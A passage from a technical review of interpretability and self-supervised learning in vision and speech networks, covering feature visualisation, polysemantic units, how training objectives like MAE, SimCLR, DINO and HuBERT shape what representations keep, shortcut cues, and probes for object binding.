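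The rotation test used networks trained with labels, but there is reason to expect special units in Le and colleagues' network too. Rotating the filter outputs and the rebuilding weights together leaves the reconstruction error unchanged but changes the pooling penalty. For example, outputs of 5 and 0 in two different pools give a penalty of 5. A rotation of 45 degrees turns them into about 3.5 and 3.5, which raises the penalty to about 7. The loss is therefore lower for some sets of filters than for their rotated versions.

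However, training without labels doesn't reliably produce object detectors. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained on self-supervised tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

Because their threshold is low, a unit can match a concept better than random directions do and still be a poor detector of it. Gale and colleagues looked at three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses, each from a different network. They found bus pictures scattered among many others that activated the units just as strongly. For each unit, no single category accounted for three-quarters of the 60 images that activated it most strongly.

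### Images computed to excite a unit

Feature visualisation is the usual name for computing an image that strongly activates a unit. A program starts from an arbitrary image, works out how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Le and colleagues solved

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

where f(x) is the unit's activation for image x. The constraint stops the program from raising the activation simply by making all the pixel values larger. Without further restrictions the result often looks like noise, so later methods add rules that favour smooth or natural-looking images. Some of what a viewer recognises may then come from those rules.

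Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an image optimised to activate a unit can be unrelated to how that unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained classifier, including a unit that distinguished photographs from images under optimisation, which is easy because optimisation starts from noise. For photographs, the circuit passed on the response of a feather unit, and for images under optimisation it passed on that of a donut unit. The combined unit responded to feathers in photographs, but the image optimised to activate it showed a donut. When they manipulated every unit in the final layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

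Few networks contain such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified classifier. If an optimised cat image shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from optimised images were no more similar to those from photographs of the same class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

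They also proved that even an ideal visualisation, which identifies the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation on a new image than guessing the midpoint, without further knowledge of the network. For any unit, there is another possible function with the same two extremes and very different values in between. This is a worst-case result, and visualisations may still help with the functions that networks actually learn. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

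Lists of top examples have a different bias, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. High activations are usually rarer than moderate ones. If images become half as common with each step up in activation, half of those above any cut-off lie within one step of it. A sample from above the cut-off will then consist largely of images that only just qualify, and moving the cut-off can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues propose drawing images from

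q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is how probable image x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. This keeps the images as close to natural ones as a given average activation allows. They drew the samples with an image generator and tried the method on features from DINOv3, a recent network trained without labels.

### How well people can predict a response

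If top examples or optimised images explain a unit, they should help people predict its response to new pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated part of a classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing optimised images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Photographs, the simpler method, worked better for both experts and beginners.

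The new photographs in that experiment were also extreme cases. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on nine networks. People scored around 80 per cent with photographs, and scores were no higher for larger networks or those trained on more data. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimised images it was close to guessing. So people mostly learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs.

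Even on the easy version, scores overstate what people understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it but replaced the strongest examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, presumably because the weakest examples let them rule out one of the answers. Zimmermann and colleagues had ranked the first network as slightly easier to interpret, at 83 against 80 per cent, but subtracting the baselines of 60.0 and 53.6 per cent reverses the order.

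Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that participants could not pass by eliminating wrong answers. Participants studied the images that activated a feature most strongly, with the active regions marked, and an image optimised to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, or described the feature in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single units. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a network trained with labels scored 86. Features from DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2, both trained without labels, scored 79.6 and 71.

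People can therefore predict a good deal about features learned without labels, but their confidence is a poor guide to how much. Of the six networks in the study, participants described DINOv2's features most confidently but agreed least about what those features were.

Better pictures may help. In a study with 58 people, *VITAL* (2025) found that its optimised images were easier to understand than those of an earlier method. Participants either rated how well an image fitted a word or a set of photographs, or described the image. These tasks measure how clear an image is to people, but a clear image may not show how the unit responds to photographs.

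### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to several kinds of input. Bau and colleagues found one that responded to white ellipsoids and to jets, which look somewhat alike. Other combinations are harder to explain. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies networks that process both pictures and text, describes one unit that responds strongly to donuts and carrots, and another that responds to people in some pictures and brackets in others.

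When a unit responds to several patterns, both example lists and optimised images can mislead. If the list is short and one pattern activates the unit more strongly than the rest, the list may show only that pattern. An optimised image may combine several patterns. *I know it when I see it* (2017) cites an observation by Olah and colleagues that many optimised images are "strange mixtures of ideas", which suggested to them that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

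One remedy is to keep the unit but sort its inputs into groups. *DUNE* (2026) does this with the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, so a unit that responds to both donuts and carrots would give one group for each. Including more regions adds weaker activations, which may contain patterns that a shorter list misses.

Another remedy is to look for directions that each respond to one thing. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field rated single units and sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the units in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

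## How the training task decides what a network keeps

The face unit that Le and colleagues found kept much of its response when a face moved or the head turned. A feature is invariant to a change if the change leaves its value the same. In symbols, f is invariant to a transformation t when

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every input x, although researchers usually settle for approximate equality. Invariance costs information. If a representation is exactly the same for a red car and for the same car painted blue, no later layer can work out the colour. A representation with the same numbers for every picture would be invariant to everything and useless, so a network has to stay constant under some changes and vary under others.

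The loss influences what a network keeps, because some information helps lower the error and other information is useless or even harmful. A plain autoencoder can lower its error by keeping anything that affects many pixels. Newer training tasks hide or alter part of the data, which changes what is useful to keep.

### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing missing parts of a picture. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each picture into 196 square patches and removed 75 per cent at random. The encoder, the part researchers keep after training, processes the remaining 49 patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the missing patches from the encoder's output. The loss is the average squared error over those pixels.

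Information about a visible patch lowers this loss only if it helps to predict another patch. The colour of the light, the direction of a contour and the kind of animal in the picture all help. The exact position of each blade of grass does not, because it is almost no use for predicting individual blades in another patch. Squared error also favours averages. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting ½ always gives a squared error of ¼, while predicting 0 or 1 gives ½ on average. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes the task similarly, with the encoder inferring information that the patches share and the decoder using it to derive the missing ones.

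Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so the task can be too easy. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) warns that a network could predict a patch just from the pixels next to it. To find out how much to hide, He and colleagues trained networks with different shares of the patches missing. They then trained a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 54.6 per cent with little hidden to 73.5 per cent with three-quarters hidden. It was only 66.0 per cent when they kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, so that every hidden patch touched a visible one.

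A network trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture gains nothing by ignoring colour. Changing the picture's colours before hiding the patches alters the visible and hidden parts together, so the encoder still has to record colour for the decoder to get the missing pixels right. Adding such changes to random cropping lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.5 to 71.9 per cent.

### Telling a match from other pictures

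In contrastive learning, random alterations of the data, called augmentations, define the task. A program makes two altered versions, or views, of every picture in a batch. For each view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same picture from among the views of all the others. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR, which crops, recolours and blurs the pictures. Its loss for one view is a form of what researchers call InfoNCE:

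loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the network's outputs for the view and its match. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over all candidates k, including the match. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts.

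Suppose the output encodes only colour, as (1, 0) for a reddish view and (0, 1) for a greenish one, and let τ be 0.5. A reddish view has four candidates, of which two are reddish (its match and a view of another picture) and two are greenish. Each reddish candidate contributes exp(2) ≈ 7.39 to the sum and each greenish one contributes exp(0) = 1. The match therefore has 7.39/16.78, or 44 per cent, of the total, and the loss is 0.82. If the output were the same for every picture, the match would have 25 per cent and the loss would be 1.39, so encoding colour lowers the loss.

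Now suppose a program recolours the match at random, so that it is greenish half the time, while the other candidates stay the same. When the match is greenish, its share is 1/10.39, or about 10 per cent, and the loss is 2.34. Using colour, which helped before, now gives an average loss of 1.58, which is higher than if the output ignored colour.

When a network is trained to match two crops of the same photograph, information about what the photograph shows is useful because both crops usually show parts of the same object or scene. The object's position and size are poor clues because they vary from crop to crop. For idealised data, theorists have proved that this kind of training separates the content that augmentations leave unchanged from the style that they change.

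Experiments with photographs broadly agree. Chen and colleagues observed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell crops of one picture from crops of another. When they raised colour distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to full strength, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent. For networks trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent. This fits the explanation, because colour alone can't solve the labelled task and is sometimes a real clue to the category.

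Contrastive learning works badly when the two views of an image differ only in colour. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites an accuracy of 18.8 per cent for colour distortion alone, compared with 56.3 per cent for colour distortion and cropping together. Without separate crops, every edge is in the same place in both views, so a network can presumably match the views by their edges without representing what they show.

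Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network loses track of the augmentations. SimCLR computes its loss from the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which researchers remove after training. For this test, the team added rotations by multiples of 90 degrees to the augmentations and trained probes to identify the rotation. A probe on the layer before the head, which is the layer researchers use, was right 67.6 per cent of the time. A probe on the head's output was right 25.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the head had removed nearly all trace of the rotation.

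The invariance was also incomplete at the head's output, where a probe distinguished colour views from greyscale ones with 97.4 per cent accuracy, against a base rate of 80 per cent. Using the loss to predict what a network discards is therefore most reliable for layers close to the loss, and even there the prediction needs checking. Layers in MAE have similarly different roles. With a decoder one block deep instead of eight, accuracy dropped from 73.5 to 65.5 per cent, which He and colleagues attribute to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction.

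Doing better at the training task doesn't guarantee more useful features. A variant of SimCLR that compared outputs without first scaling them to equal length found the match 92.1 per cent of the time but reached only 57.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A version with scaling found the match 87.8 per cent of the time and reached 64.4 per cent accuracy. The best augmentations also depend on the intended use. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021), which applies SimCLR to pictures of auroras, colour distortion helped classification somewhat but made the features worse for clustering and other tasks.

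### Matching a slowly changing copy

DINO, the method of *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), has no wrong answers to reject. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, for a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student receives both large and small ones. After each training step, the program updates the teacher's weights:

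teacher ← μ · teacher + (1 − μ) · student

Since μ is just below 1, the teacher is a slowly changing average of past versions of the student. Each network outputs probabilities over many unnamed categories. The loss is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and pₖ is the student's.

The two networks could agree perfectly by putting every picture in the same category. This failure, known as collapse, makes the output invariant to every difference between pictures. DINO prevents it with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts the average output over many pictures, which stops one category from always getting the highest probability. Sharpening makes the probabilities more extreme, which stops them from being equal for all categories. In an experiment in *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024), DINO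 collapsed without centring.

If the student's crop contains only a dog's ear and the teacher's contains the whole dog, the student can match the teacher only by using what the ear reveals about the dog. This should favour information about the kind of animal over information about its position in the frame. But the small crops may matter less than this example suggests. DINO's score on a test of how well the regions it weights most match the objects in a picture fell only from 45.9 to 45.1 without the small crops.

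DINO's loss depends on one output for each whole crop, but many uses, such as tracing the edge of a road, need a good representation of every patch. Later versions add a task called iBOT, which hides patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output for them. MAE also fills in hidden patches, but iBOT's targets are learned representations instead of pixels, so they need not contain exact colours or textures.

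*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) combined the two tasks in a network with 6.7 billion parameters, using two large and eight small crops of each picture. The pictures had no labels, but an automatic procedure chose 1,689 million of them from about 17 billion on Instagram to cover visual content evenly. The researchers added others from existing research collections. In a shorter trial, training on this mixture instead of the unselected pool raised accuracy at naming plant and animal species from 70.1 to 87.0 per cent.

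During the long training run, accuracy at classifying whole pictures kept rising, but accuracy at marking out objects patch by patch fell after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level. The representations of individual patches also became more like that of the whole picture. Training for agreement between crops rewards information about the whole picture, and the iBOT loss was not enough to balance this.

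Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patches with an extra term in the loss, called Gram anchoring:

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the student's representation of one patch, scaled to length 1. X_G contains the corresponding rows from the teacher as it was before the decline. Each product is a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches. The term therefore preserves the pattern of similarities but lets the representations themselves change. Results on patch-level tasks improved within 10,000 steps.

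*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks of four sizes trained with and without iBOT, keeping the other settings the same. iBOT improved classification at every size, but its effect on local information depended on size in a way that would be hard to predict from the loss.

In the two smaller networks, colour and texture remained about as easy to decode, but the networks became 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points worse at matching patches of a crop to the right region of the full picture. In the two larger networks, matching improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all six measures of colour, edges and texture became harder to decode from the final layer. Weng and colleagues caution that this drop doesn't prove the information is gone, because they used linear probes and a more complex probe might recover it. They also measured an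 MAE for comparison. Average colour was still easy to decode from its deep layers, as one would expect from its pixel loss, although its training also differed from that of the DINO networks in other ways.

### Predicting hidden sound

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the contrastive idea within a single recording. Its network converts the waveform into a sequence of representations, one every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. The program hides about half of them, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and later layers use the rest to pick the right code for each hidden moment from 101 candidates. The codes come from a learned inventory with up to 102,400 combinations, so similar sounds can share a code.

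The 100 wrong answers come from other hidden moments in the same recording. If the recording has only one speaker, all the candidates share a voice, so recognising it rules none of them out, whereas it could rule out most wrong answers taken from other people's recordings. The candidates differ in whatever changes from moment to moment, above all the speech sounds. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, had applied the same principle to pictures by taking all the patches in a question from one photograph, so that lighting and overall colour would not reveal the answer.

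The network may still keep information about the speaker. The same vowel has different formants in different voices, so information about the voice may help to predict a hidden vowel's code. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review, reports that taking wrong answers from the same sequence works well for classifying phonemes, the sound categories that distinguish words in a language. That supports the prediction about speech sounds but doesn't show how much information about the speaker remains. The codes probably help with phoneme classification too. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) notes that speech naturally clusters into units related to phonemes, which biases a network with a limited set of codes towards those units.

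The features keep a lot of information about words. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech, the largest network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on clean recordings when combined with a separate language model.

HuBERT, by Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), replaces the choice between candidates with a classification task. Before training, k-means clustering sorts short stretches of sound into 100 groups by their MFCCs. The network receives the waveform with parts hidden and predicts the group of each hidden stretch. For a second round, Hsu and colleagues formed 500 groups from the activations of the first network's sixth layer and trained a new network to predict them.

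MFCCs leave out most information about pitch, so the first round does little to train a network to keep it. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained both kinds of network and probed every layer. At the end of HuBERT's first round, the probes could still account for 82 to 89 per cent of the variation in pitch, depending on the layer. By the end of the second round, the average for the middle layers had fallen to 78 per cent.

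In SimCLR, random recolouring makes an output that encodes colour worse at the task, so the network learns to discard colour. HuBERT's loss, by contrast, has no term that penalises keeping pitch, and a network can retain useless information for a long time when nothing penalises it.

Tanibata and colleagues also compared the two rounds after the same number of training steps. Phonemes were easiest to decode from the fifth layer in the first round and from the ninth in the second. Since the network's design and the form of the loss were the same, the difference must come from the targets.

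### Lens fringes, textures and microphones

Data contain many regularities that help with a training task but are not what researchers hoped a network would learn. Doersch and colleagues trained a network to tell which of eight positions around one image patch a second patch came from. They expected this to require recognising objects and their parts. Lines running from one patch into the next would make the task too easy, so they separated the patches by a gap of half a patch and shifted each one slightly at random. The network still treated some patches as similar because they came from the same part of the image, whatever they showed.

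The cause was the camera lens, which focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre. The resulting green and magenta fringes show where in the frame each patch was, and therefore how two patches were arranged. To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's position directly. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

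Choosing the best images overstates the network's accuracy. But removing the green–magenta component of the colours raised the error to 0.321, so more than half of the network's advantage depended on that component. Some of that dependence may have come from ordinary colours, such as green grass at the bottom of a picture.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) found the same problem in a task of rearranging shuffled tiles. It defines a shortcut as information that helps with the training task but not with the task the features are later meant for. Its remedies include leaving gaps between tiles, giving every tile the same brightness and contrast, and training on some greyscale pictures. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that colour fringes differ between lenses, which makes them an imperfect clue, but a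 network can still use them.

Texture is a harder case because it belongs to the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9 per cent of people's answers and 22.1 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained with labels.

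To test whether the training data caused this texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This breaks the link between texture and category but mostly preserves shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. They also trained a network that could use only small squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how the squares were arranged. Its five best guesses included the right category for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 10.0 per cent of repainted pictures for a network of the same design. So tiny pieces of surface do predict the category in ordinary photographs.

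Those classifiers learned from labels, but training a network to match crops could also encourage it to rely on texture, because two crops of an elephant often share its skin but not its outline. In the two larger sizes of network that Weng and colleagues trained in 2026, iBOT made texture harder to decode from the final layer, while accuracy at marking out objects rose by 7.7 and 9.1 points. This suggests that patch prediction moves the representation away from fine texture. It doesn't show whether such a network would classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat or an elephant, because a network may rely heavily on information that a linear probe decodes poorly.

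Recordings contain traces of the microphone and the room. These stay roughly constant during a recording, so, like the speaker's voice, they don't help wav2vec 2.0 reject wrong answers. They can still mislead people who interpret the features. Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks read by volunteers, who presumably used their own equipment at home. A feature that distinguishes these speakers may partly be responding to their microphones. Recording the same person with two microphones would show whether it does. To make features less sensitive to noise, *wav2vec-Switch* (2021) trains on recordings paired with noisy versions of themselves, much as SimCLR pairs differently coloured views of an image.

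A network that uses lens fringes to work out a patch's position is using real information in its data, since the fringes are produced by the camera's optics and do reveal position. But its success at the task is not evidence that it recognises objects. Similarly, a feature that responds to elephant skin is a good guide to elephants in ImageNet, but labelling it "elephant" leads to errors on pictures where elephant skin and elephant shape do not occur together.

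Some shortcuts, however, reveal nothing about the data. SimCLR's network rescales its activations using averages over a batch of pictures. If each processor computes these averages only for its own share of the batch, both views of a picture carry traces of the same averages, and the network can lower its loss by using those traces to match the views. A feature learned this way would reflect only how the batch was divided among processors. Chen and colleagues prevented this by pooling the averages across all processors.

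## Objects in image models

Saying that a network "represents objects" may mean only that it has features that track a category, such as a feature that responds to elephants but doesn't distinguish one elephant from another. It may instead mean that the network marks out a region, so that we can read off which pixels are elephant and which are grass. Or it may mean that the network binds parts to an individual, so that a trunk is grouped with the legs of the same elephant and not with those of the elephant beside it.

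Binding parts of an image to individual objects differs from grouping them by category or separating them from the background. Two identical cars parked bumper to bumper share a category, and an outline of all the car regions covers both, so only binding to individuals separates them. A rider and a horse differ in category, but an outline of whatever stands out from the background covers both. When a lamp post hides the middle of a car, it splits the visible region into two pieces that belong to the same car.

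There is plenty of evidence that image models learn object categories. With DINO, researchers can show this without training a probe. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* labelled each new photograph by a vote among the 20 labelled photographs with the most similar representations, and the label was correct for 78.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs. But this test gives one label to a whole photograph, so it doesn't show where the object is.

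### Outlines without labels

The networks in this research are mostly vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a representation for each. In every layer, several attention heads pass information between patches. A head computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called its query, key and value. It compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

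Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query. Patch i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by Aᵢⱼ, so the weights show which parts of the picture it takes information from. The network also has a summary token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them. DINO computes its loss from this token.

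In DINO's last layer, the summary token's weights often trace the main object, although the network was never given outlines. The DINO paper took the patches that together received 60 per cent of the weight and measured their overlap with masks drawn by people, using the IoU score from Network Dissection. DINO scored 45.9 per cent, a network of the same design trained with labels scored 27.3, and an untrained one scored 22.0. Training with labels therefore added about 5 points, and DINO's training added about 24.

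The gap is much smaller when the test uses the patches instead of the summary token. The researchers followed objects through videos by matching patches in one frame to similar patches in the next. DINO scored 69.9, and a network of the same size trained with labels scored 66.0. So the patches of a network trained with labels still seem to contain much of the information about regions, even though the summary token's attention doesn't show it.

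The attention maps are also noisy, because the summary token has to describe the whole picture. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, ignored that token and compared patches with one another in every head of every layer. They found heads that separate objects from background in the middle layers as well as the last, and some heads in the last layer that did not separate them at all. Choosing heads this way improved an existing method for drawing a box around an object. On one standard collection, the share of photographs with a correct box rose from 18.3 to 30.7 per cent with DINOv2 and from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent with DINOv3. The method separates foreground from background but, as they note, not one object from another, so a rider and horse would come out as one shape.

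Newer methods propose many masks for each picture. *Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image generator trained to remove noise from captioned pictures. It places a grid of points on a photograph and lets each point spread to other patches, faster where the generator's attention between patches is stronger. It merges similar results at six levels of coarseness to get masks for parts, objects and larger areas, then trains a smaller network on these masks.

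The usual measure is average recall. This is the share of objects marked by people that some proposed mask matches, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the smaller network reached 37.4 per cent, or 42.2 per cent with more pictures and extra masks from a detector based on DINO. SAM, which trained on over a billion annotated masks, reached 49.6 per cent. On a collection in which the parts of objects are marked, the network without the detector reached 27.1 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for SAM.

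No person drew masks for this training, so much of what people mark as a region must be recoverable from pictures and captions. But each method could propose up to 1,000 masks per picture, and recall does not penalize extra ones. The list could contain each of two cars, both cars together and a single wheel, with nothing to show which is the object. Hümmer and colleagues also made their first masks by treating every connected area as separate, which would split the car behind the lamp post into two objects.

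### Whether two patches belong together

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for individual objects more directly. They took pairs of patches from the same photograph and trained a probe to predict whether both lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined each object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6 per cent of the pairs.

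Their most successful probe is quadratic:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the representations of the two patches, W is a learned table of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The term xᵀWy multiplies every number in x by every number in y and adds up the products, weighted by W. The probe keeps W symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

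A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the scores, can't reliably tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one direction in the representation has the value +1 on the left car and −1 on the right car. Two patches from the left car add up to 2, two from the right car to −2, and one from each to 0. No single threshold puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the two values instead gives 1 when the patches come from the same car and −1 when they come from different cars, so a threshold at zero separates the two cases.

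DINOv2-Large reached 90.2 per cent accuracy. A network trained with ImageNet labels reached 84.2 per cent, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, reached 82.9 per cent. MAE reached 76.3 per cent, slightly less than the 77.2 per cent that Li and colleagues got from a simple rule that labels two patches "same" whenever their representations are closer than a fixed threshold. They concluded that binding in vision transformers depends on the training objective and is not automatic.

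Many of these pairs, however, can be told apart by category alone, such as a patch of car and a patch of road. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a probe that guesses each patch's category and compares the guesses. The quadratic probe did better from the middle layers onwards, so it must use something besides the category labels.

For a harder case, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers it mostly grouped patches by individual object, and in the last layers it treated all the red cars as one. They proved that an attention layer would give two identical patches identical outputs if the network didn't also encode where each patch is, so position has to play a part in telling the identical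 cars apart. Position became harder to decode near the end of the network, at about the depth where the probe began treating the red cars as one object.

The probe also linked separate visible pieces of one half-hidden animal in a photograph of overlapping deer, but a few selected pictures can't show how often it succeeds.

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's representation that carries it. They then shuffled this part among the patches of a picture and trained new linear classifiers on the result. The score for marking out individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the score for categories fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead used the true outlines to give all patches of an object the same average signal, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0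 per cent.

Marking out categories doesn't require telling two cars apart, so the drop in that score suggests the shuffled part also carried information about categories. Li and colleagues did not report shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part, and they caution that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance. The result shows that DINOv2 depends on something in this part of the representation, but it may not be the identity of individual objects.

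### A signal that fades with distance

If a network represented a bus as a single object, it should link the headlights to the rear wheels as reliably as it links two neighbouring windows. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this on DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the same kind of probe, trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Singal then compared only same-object pairs, from objects of similar size, so that differences in object size alone could not explain any drop in the probe's accuracy with distance.

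For DINOv3 and objects of at least 64 patches, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" was 0.74 for patches less than 3 patches apart, 0.60 at 6 to 10 and 0.50 at 22 to 32. Smaller objects gave nearly the same curve. The fall roughly follows

P(same | D) = a · e^(−D/λ) + c

where D is the distance in patches. The first term fades with distance and c is a floor that remains. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43, so the fading part halves about every four patches. CLIP gave a similar curve. MAE gave none, because the probe could barely detect a signal there. Large objects contain more distant pairs, and accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 per cent for those of 64 or more.

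How well the probe separates objects seems to depend on their category. It was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even when Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. With a simple measure of similarity between patches, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. So the probe may group the two ends of a long bus partly because both belong to the class "bus", which would also lead it to group them with another bus behind.

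Singal found the fall with three types of probe and attributes it to the representation, but the training pairs could also explain it. Patches of different objects are usually farther apart than patches of the same object, so a probe that can read position will learn to rate distant pairs as less likely to belong together. Singal lists the typical shapes of objects and the encoding of position among the possible causes, and the experiments don't separate them. The results are good evidence that these probes fail on large objects, but weaker evidence that the network has no information linking distant parts.

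### Hidden objects and mixed-up properties

Partial hiding made almost no difference to how well objects bind in Singal's test. Partly hidden objects at first appeared to bind 8 to 10 points better, but only because they tended to be larger. Compared with fully visible objects of similar size, they bound 0.3 points better in DINOv3 and 1.3 points worse in DINOv2.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found a clear effect of hiding on a different kind of binding, that of properties to objects. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a red circle and a blue square, so a list of properties can't tell them apart. They defined the binding information in a representation Z as

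I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O records which combinations are present, H(O) is the uncertainty about O before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. In computer-generated scenes of simple solids, they lowered the camera so that more objects hid one another. The share of the uncertainty that DINOv2's representation resolved, beyond what the list of properties already settles, fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent.

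The two results are compatible. Singal's probe compares two patches that are both in view. Huang and colleagues' probe uses a representation averaged over all the patches to predict the colour and shape of objects that may be mostly out of view.

In flat pictures of 18 coloured shapes, the best probe on DINOv2's summary token recovered 19.4 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty, while a probe that could select among the patches recovered 36.8. A linear probe on the summary token recovered only 0.3 bits beyond what the lists of colours and shapes gave.

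### Individuals in the attention pattern

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) uses a stricter test than IsSameObject. Each pair of patches comes from objects of one category, such as zebras, and for each distance and direction between patches, as many pairs come from one zebra as from two. Neither category nor distance can then show whether two patches belong to the same object. The researchers trained no probe and used only quantities the network already computes, although they chose the best layer and head using labelled pictures before testing on other pictures. The score is the chance that a random same-object pair gets a higher value than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

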